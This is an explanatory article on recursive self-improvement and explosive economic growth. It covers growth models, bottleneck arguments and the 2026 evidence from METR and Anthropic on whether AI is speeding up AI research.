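Automating the first quarter of the work adds little, but going from 50% to 60% doubles the rate of progress. At two-thirds, progress in the model accelerates indefinitely instead of settling. (Whitfill and Wu derive a matching condition with a fixed supply of computing power in place of people.) The exact threshold depends on φ and λ, which nobody knows well. It would also be higher if people were left with tasks that no amount of extra work elsewhere could replace. In every column after the first, AI systems help to build better AI systems that help with the next round, so each case meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, although the effect is very weak when people supply three-quarters of the work.

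Kremer's loop of people and ideas meets the condition for an explosion, although no system in it redesigns itself. In the simplest version of his model, φ and λ are both 1, so their sum is 2, well above the threshold. The equation is the same as the one for AI researchers. Better ploughs led to more inventors, but farmers could not design children with better brains. Each round also took a human generation, whereas a company with spare chips can copy an AI system in far less time.

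A process can therefore have feedback strong enough to cause hyperbolic growth without being recursive self-improvement. To count as recursive self-improvement, AI research must produce better or more AI researchers, which then do further AI research. How much this loop matters depends on how much of the work people still do.

### Three loops that reach further into industry

An AI company that automates its own research still buys chips from other companies, whose engineers and factory workers may be human. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought distinguished three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of this supply chain AI takes over.

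| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | What stays outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and training data | Chip design and chip production |
| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips | Chip production |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Little, if robots do the physical work |

The software loop could be the fastest, because a company can install a better program on the chips it already owns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could then become extremely powerful very quickly despite hardware limits. But Whitfill and Wu's objection matters most here, because the number of chips available for experiments doesn't grow.

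Including chip design eases that shortage, as each new generation of chips can run more experiments. It also makes each round slower, because a factory would need time to make the chips even if AI systems finished the design in an afternoon. A full-stack loop can add factories as well as improve designs, so it could continue after software and chip designs had reached their limits. People or robots would first have to build those factories and the power stations to run them.

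A finite-time singularity in any of the three loops would need rounds that shrink towards zero length, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Training a new model takes time, and building a factory takes much longer.

The three loops also differ in how much they would change the rest of technology. A software loop could make AI systems far more capable within a year while houses, aircraft and farms stayed almost the same, so recursive self-improvement could come before any broad acceleration. A full-stack loop would need robots, mines and electricity on a huge scale, so it could hardly run for long without speeding up many other industries. Outside observers might find it hard to tell from a general industrial boom. One test is whether growth would continue if people stopped adding their own labour and money, as it would in a self-sustaining loop but not in an ordinary boom.

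### What a wider definition costs

Some writers apply the term "recursive" improvement to much more than AI systems that design AI systems. Under Ord's inclusive definition, nobody has to decide in advance how much automation is enough to qualify, but the term then implies nothing about how fast progress will be.

Genewein and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as AI that helps with its own research and development, and divide it into three mechanisms modelled on human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes an AI system's code or hardware design. "Memetic" improvement comes from anything an AI system produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or better training data. Its human counterpart is the textbook. In "cooperative" improvement, AI agents specialise and use the resources they save to support more agents, which can specialise further. Its human counterpart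 is the division of labour. They note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

This wider view is useful because it includes more than AI systems that rewrite their own code. For example, AlphaZero learned from its own games, and developers now train some models on text that earlier models produced.

But if saving knowledge for later use counts as recursive improvement, then writing, schools and libraries count too. All technological evolution would then be one long process of recursive improvement, with AI as its latest stage. The last ten thousand years of economic growth would seem to be direct evidence of what self-improving AI systems will do, even though that growth depended on births and on human brains that nobody redesigned. An AI company could also truthfully announce that recursive improvement had begun at its laboratory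 when its researchers had only read one another's papers.

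## Could the whole economy speed up without AI that improves itself?

Growth economists argue that the whole economy could speed up without self-improving AI if machines could do people's work. The number of human workers grows slowly however rich a country becomes, but companies can build more machines whenever they can afford them. With machines doing people's work, the workforce would grow like any other kind of capital, even if the machines' design never improved. Forecasters disagree about how much faster the economy would then grow. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over a decade.

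### When factories can make workers

In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last if no extra people work with them. If labour earns 70% of income, a standard model implies that doubling the machines alone raises output by only about 23%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. Once the machines are worth five times yearly output, all the investment goes to replacements, and growth stops unless technology improves or the workforce grows.

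If machines do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output. Economists write this as Y = AK, where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of that stock produces in a year. Then

growth rate = share of output invested × A − rate of wear.

If A is 0.4, machines worth 100 produce 40 a year, of which 10 goes into new machines. Machines worth 5 wear out, so the stock reaches 105 and growth is 5% a year. If A is 0.8, the same machines produce 80, of which 20 goes into new machines. After the same wear, the stock reaches 115 and growth is 15%. Explosive growth, meaning 30% a year or more, would need an A of at least 1.4.

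With a constant A, output in this model grows exponentially, so the growth rate would jump once, when machines took over the work, and then stay at its new level. It would rise again if someone, who could be a human engineer, found a way to make the machines more cheaply. Robin Hanson modelled something similar in 2001. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), growth in his model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve.

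The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such forecasts rely on the AK model, in which machines never have diminishing returns. Factories need land, for instance, which nobody can manufacture. But mild diminishing returns would take a long time to matter. If output rose in proportion to K^0.95 instead of K, where K is the stock of machines, a hundredfold increase in K would cut its growth rate from 15% to about 11%.

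### Davidson's threshold and the arguments for reaching it

Davidson set the 30% threshold in his 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, which asked whether growth could exceed it by 2100. According to his short summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years. He argues that AI could restart the old feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas and those ideas supported more people, except that the added workers would be AI systems built in factories. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

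Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research organisation Epoch AI, give three reasons to expect explosive growth from AI that can do nearly all human work.

- **More workers produce more ideas.** The American figures of Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. Doubling all the machines, including those that do research, would therefore raise output about 2.5-fold, and growth would keep accelerating. This remains true even if doubling the machines alone, with technology unchanged, raised output by only 60%.
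- **Digital workers may be cheap.** Even with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% in their model if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They estimate that a chip matching the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000, which meets the condition if s is 20%.
- **Automation could cause a temporary surge.** If AI took over 90% of tasks and people moved to the rest, output could rise a hundredfold. Spread over 17 years, that would be more than 30% a year, even if growth then fell back.

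Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for digital workers depends heavily on how much computing they assume the brain does. If it does ten times as much, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the condition fails unless people invest everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that computing prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. But their figure leaves out robot bodies, and industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000 each at the time. The argument also depends on software being as efficient as the human brain.

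Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections and judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. If each had an independent 10% chance of preventing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 61%. But they think the objections tend to be correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them. If AI can do most or all tasks, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

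### The GATE model and its $25 trillion investment

*GATE* (2025) describes a simulation that Epoch AI later built around the same idea. In the model, investment buys chips and better algorithms, the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that economic growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do roughly 50 to 70%. They then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt how far automation can go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive at around full automation.

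The default dates are much less believable. The model produced growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, when a $500 billion project was considered huge. One reason is that GATE calculates what a benevolent planner would invest to give people the most consumption over time, rather than predicting what companies will do. Real investors capture only part of the gains, but adding that obstacle to the model barely changed the 2025 figure, and Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain the gap.

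GATE contains a feedback loop, since AI raises the output that pays for better AI. But this loop runs through the whole economy, including chip factories and the power supply. Potlogea and Ho say the model cannot produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which AI improves rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly changes. The rapid growth in the model comes mainly from a growing supply of digital workers.

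### More researchers or better ones?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus more on new technology than on economic growth that comes from making more of the same goods. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. They call the slower version "a century in a decade", which would fit the inventions and political crises of the last hundred years into ten.

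Much of the speed-up could happen if AI only added researchers. People would build an AI system that can do research as well as they can, then run many copies of it on a growing stock of chips. The copies would work on medicines, materials and energy, and companies and robots would turn the results into products. None of these steps requires an AI system that designs a better one. Self-improvement matters if AI has to far surpass human researchers, or if the supply of researchers has to grow faster than people can build chips and improve software.

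Jones's idea production function gives a rough estimate of how many researchers this would take. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. With those values, if technology is improving by 1% a year, fitting the next hundred years of progress into ten would require research effort to grow by about 80% a year, or roughly 370-fold over the decade. If the number of chips grew tenfold, each chip would also have to run 37 times as many researchers. Human programmers might find some of that efficiency gain, but AI systems would probably have to find much of it, and the process would then include recursive self-improvement.

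In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues start from that loop instead and describe how the resulting intelligence could speed up research and production in the rest of the economy.

### How one slow task can hold back the rest

The best-known objection comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argued in a 2017 working paper that growth depends on the tasks that remain hard to automate. Suppose a building firm needs equal amounts of design and construction, and its output is

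2 ÷ (1/design + 1/construction).

At first both are 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over design.

| Amount of design | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if the designers stop working | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Output if the designers become builders | 3.33 | 3.92 | 4 |

Even unlimited design only doubles output, or quadruples it if the designers retrain. The effect on growth also fades. If design improves by 50% a year and construction by 1%, with nobody changing jobs, output grows by 21% in the first year but by only 1.6% in the eleventh, because by then design is so plentiful that more of it adds little.

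Computing seems to have followed this pattern. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at around 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue, however, that earlier inventions are a poor guide because none could replace human labour in general. In the example, that would mean AI and robots eventually doing the construction too. Aghion and his co-authors also allowed for explosive growth if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

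Much therefore depends on how well the economy can replace some tasks with more of others, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. In the building firm it is 0.5. Unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited if the elasticity is 1 or above, but not if it is lower. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and consider what would happen if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. GATE's default is equivalent to about 0.6. The same formula gives very different one-off gains in output at 0.3 and 0.6.

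| Elasticity | Displaced workers stay idle | Everything freed moves to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 180% |

The right-hand column is an upper limit, because former office workers would also need tools and buildings for their new jobs. Studies of how easily machines replace labour don't settle which elasticity is right. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but neither figure directly measures substitution between tasks.

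Jones and Tonetti also simulated economic growth as AI gradually automates both research and production. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The faster scenario starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it describes an economy that was already speeding up before the simulation began.

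To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, so the slower forecast depends on an uncertain measurement.

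The paper set off much of the argument in 2026. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to their views on these bottlenecks. He cites a version of the forecast in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation to come much sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls faster growth "distinctly possible", but only after AI has automated the vast majority of the bottlenecks.

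The behavioural economist Alex Imas raised the separate question of whether anyone would buy all the output. The AK model assumes that every unit people don't consume becomes useful investment. If wages collapsed and the owners of machines spent too little, companies might have no reason to expand. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas suggests a public fund that gives everyone a share of capital income, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with oil money, to keep demand strong.

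### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy much more slowly than these models allow. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting organisations to use it. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations have to change their routines, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate during development but missed about two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Such failures are a good reason to adopt AI slowly in fields where errors can kill.

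History gives some support to the view that AI will change the economy slowly. In a February 2026 talk, Jones said that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. However, a factory owner who bought an electric motor had to rearrange the factory around it, whereas AI that could do a whole job might join a company much as a new employee does. New companies could also start with AI workers and take business from slower rivals. Both possibilities depend on AI being reliable enough to work without close supervision, and hospitals and banks would still want to test that for themselves.

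Physical experiments, such as drug trials, may slow research even if companies adopt AI quickly. If experiments were half of research and behaved like construction in the building firm, unlimited AI thinking would raise research output only two- to fourfold, compared with 370-fold in the earlier calculation. AI could choose better experiments, and robots could run more of them at once, but some trials would still have to wait for patients to age. There may also be fewer useful discoveries left to make. The Economist's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* quotes Aghion and his co-authors as saying that AI might help the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

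AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* objects that 30% growth a year would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. But Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could use about a thousand times as much energy before matching what Earth receives from the sun, and could build on nearly a hundred times as much land. At 30% growth, output would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years. The land limit therefore wouldn't prevent explosive growth, but it would end it within a generation unless each unit of output came to need less land.

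How quickly people could build the power stations and factories is a tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu find China's record reassuring, since its growth stayed around 10% a year for long periods and briefly reached about 15%. But explosive growth would need twice that peak across the whole world, and China was mostly copying technology that already existed elsewhere.

Governments could slow growth deliberately. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would hold for decades, because any country that relaxed them would gain so much. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers evaded the bans and the government had abandoned them by the 1840s. But regulators could slow growth without a worldwide ban. If they required people to do or approve a quarter of all tasks, output would still rise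 eightfold in one of Erdil and Besiroglu's more pessimistic cases. Growth would average about 30% a year if that rise took eight years, but only 7% if it took thirty.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing and AI had already begun to cause a sharp rise in economic growth, which he called a singularity. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run of Nordhaus's model, in which the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates in this run even though the rate of innovation stays constant, so the acceleration doesn't require AI that improves itself.

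Nordhaus derived six signs to look for in the data, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | Fail |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices fell slowly, except for computers | Fail |
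| Capital grows relative to output | It was shrinking slightly | Fail |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising slowly | Pass |
| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly | Pass |

Even the two signs that passed were so slow that they would take about a century or more to run their course. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to the forum post, this means not before 2100. A journal published the final version of Nordhaus's paper in 2021.

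Later figures don't clearly change the result. American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, a small move towards passing the first test. In the figures that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 100% in about 2170. Jones's slides show that computing's share of American output has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5% since the 1980s, because falling prices offset the huge growth in use. If computers could easily replace other inputs, as Nordhaus's model assumes, that share should have grown.

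These tests can show whether a gradual acceleration is under way, but they are much weaker evidence about a sudden one. Nordhaus's data came from a period when no AI system could do most office jobs, let alone most physical ones. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything looks almost the same for 75 years as one that never does. An economist applying the six tests during those years could not tell which economy would later have explosive growth.

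## Is the recent speed-up in AI a case of recursive self-improvement?

By most available measures, AI systems have improved faster since about the middle of 2024. At one company, Anthropic, the pace seems to have roughly doubled again since October 2025. Self-improvement can explain very little of the 2024 speed-up, because AI systems were doing almost no AI research at the time. It probably explains much of the later speed-up at Anthropic, although most of the best evidence is secret and nobody has shown that the feedback could sustain itself.

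### How the two main measures work

Any single test of AI is informative for only a few years, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a statistical method similar to those behind school examinations, which estimates each model's capability C and each benchmark's difficulty D together. In its basic form,

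expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If D is 140 and s is 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%. A model rates as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

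Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the index's scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A straight line on the index therefore means steady progress only as measured on that scale.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

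The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has a 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do five hours of someone's work.

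Long horizons are also hard to measure, because METR has few tasks that take people that long. Its range for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Globaia puts the latest value, from April 2026, at roughly 17 hours. The chart is therefore least reliable for the recent period, which matters most for this question.

### The speed-up of 2024

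Epoch AI estimates that the yearly rise in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points to about 15. In METR's January 2026 table, time horizons doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). METR corrected its method in March and cut recent values by up to 20%, which would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only slightly.

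The choice of starting year affects the contrast. Using data from 2023 onwards, Epoch found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI also tested how well several shapes of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines. This result favours a one-off cause, such as a new method or a burst of spending, though not decisively. Such a cause could change the slope once, whereas a self-sustaining loop should keep bending the curve upwards. In its work on the method behind the index, Epoch AI cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

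The timing is stronger evidence against self-improvement. In April 2024 researchers could use chatbots to write short pieces of code, but Anthropic first released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Claude wrote less than 5% of the company's code then, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. By May 2026 that share had passed 80%, but Epoch's data to September 2026 still showed its index rising by about 14 points a year.

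### Causes that need no self-improvement

AI companies have been buying more chips, hiring more people and finding more efficient methods for years. The figures below come from Genewein and colleagues, from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and from Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

| Input | Growth per year |
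|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5-fold over the last decade |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold, 2023–2025 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, 8-fold annualised in early 2026 |

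Better algorithms add to this by getting the same result from less computing power. Estimates of that gain range from threefold to tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate the combined effect of more hardware and better algorithms at about tenfold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, tenfold annual growth in the two combined should raise the index by about 15 points a year, which is enough to account for its recent slope without any unusual contribution from AI researchers.

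But the same calculation also predicts a rise of about 15 points a year before April 2024, when the index was rising by only 8. Inputs that grow at a constant rate can explain fast progress, but not a speed-up. Progress could only have sped up if some input started growing faster or developers found a new method.

The most likely new method is the reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and is rewarded for approaches that succeed. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with both. The dates don't match exactly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch's index but just before the break in METR's horizon. However, the estimated date of a break could easily be off by a few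 months. In Kurzweil's terms, this would be a new S-curve replacing an older one, with people still doing the inventing.

Revenue growth did speed up, and revenue pays for chips. However, Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth rises even if neither company grows any faster. Revenue also creates a feedback loop that would work even if AI systems did no research, because better models earn money that pays for still better ones.

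### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

The figure of over 80% for May comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, and refers to merged code, which is code the company has accepted into its shared software. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

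In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

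The companies measure these figures themselves, and both have reasons to make their AI look useful. Most of the figures also show how much the companies use AI, which may be very different from how much it speeds up their work. If researchers run ten times as many experiments but learn only from the best few, spending rises much more than progress.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research output had risen as a result of the increase in code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of the job, so research output should rise by less. If it rises with the square root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. In every mathematical model Kwa tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. His estimate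 assumes that a line of code is as good, and as concise, as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer programs to do the same thing, the estimate is too high. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Staff themselves give even larger estimates. Anthropic's researchers rated their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview at about four times what it would have been without AI, and in October 2026 those using the company's best internal model put the figure at about twelve times. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster.

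A more direct test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain would take people about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest.

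*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for such results. It compares an AI agent to a robot that easily picks the low apples but cannot reach the high ones. A new model may bring a quick burst of improvements, after which progress returns to the human pace until a model arrives that can make harder improvements. Measuring the agent's output during the burst would overstate its long-run usefulness.

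### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

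METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

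Much of the case depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the newest unreleased models raises it to 1.9.

Other analytical choices lower the estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores might be misleading instead.

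METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high figures for the speed-up, 1.3 and 3, give multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.1.

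This helps to reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September. The card reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, and Mowshowitz gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both are consistent with progress doubling overall and AI causing most, but not all, of the increase.

Anthropic was less certain about how much AI was speeding up its research than its public statements suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in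 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's investigators had much better access than any outsider before them, but readers can't check their reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence disagreed about how to interpret it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

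### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

If METR is right, Anthropic already meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, but many people mean something stronger. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or no human involvement. Anthropic does not yet meet the last standard, because its researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant.

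Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask whether AI could keep its own progress accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. Their calculation has three steps.

1. At 6.5 index points per factor of e, one more point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
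3. For one point to lead to another, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI had no effect on productivity in February 2025 and accept the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 was 16 points ahead of the leading Claude model of February 2025, so the gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. That is well short of 15%, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

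Feedback this weak could still speed up progress a lot. At 9%, each point of progress leads to a little over half a point more. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, progress settles at about 2.3 times the pace it would have without the loop. With a twofold productivity gain instead of a fourfold one, it settles at about 1.4 times that pace. METR's doubling is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

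The conclusion depends heavily on step 2. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort has still only tripled, that estimate lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But research effort has probably grown faster lately, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

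The average of 9% also doesn't show any recent change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the twelvefold gain that staff reported in October was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, that increase would exceed 15% per point if the newer model were less than about five points ahead of Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not published the gap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

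The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback is several times too weak, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Even feedback above the threshold might be temporary. AI helps most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. If a program already runs at 50% of the speed its hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed. The harder parts of model design would then hold back the rest, as construction did in the building firm. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also think AI could improve quickly in programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work that is harder to check. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, so it does not rule this out.

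### Why a steady trend might hide a loop

Epoch's index rose at roughly the same rate while Claude's share of Anthropic's code grew from almost nothing to 80%. If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, the index should have risen faster. One reply is that it will do so later, because an agent that helps design a model in the spring doesn't affect public scores until the company has trained, tested and released that model, perhaps in the autumn. METR's estimate is higher when it includes unreleased models, which fits this explanation.

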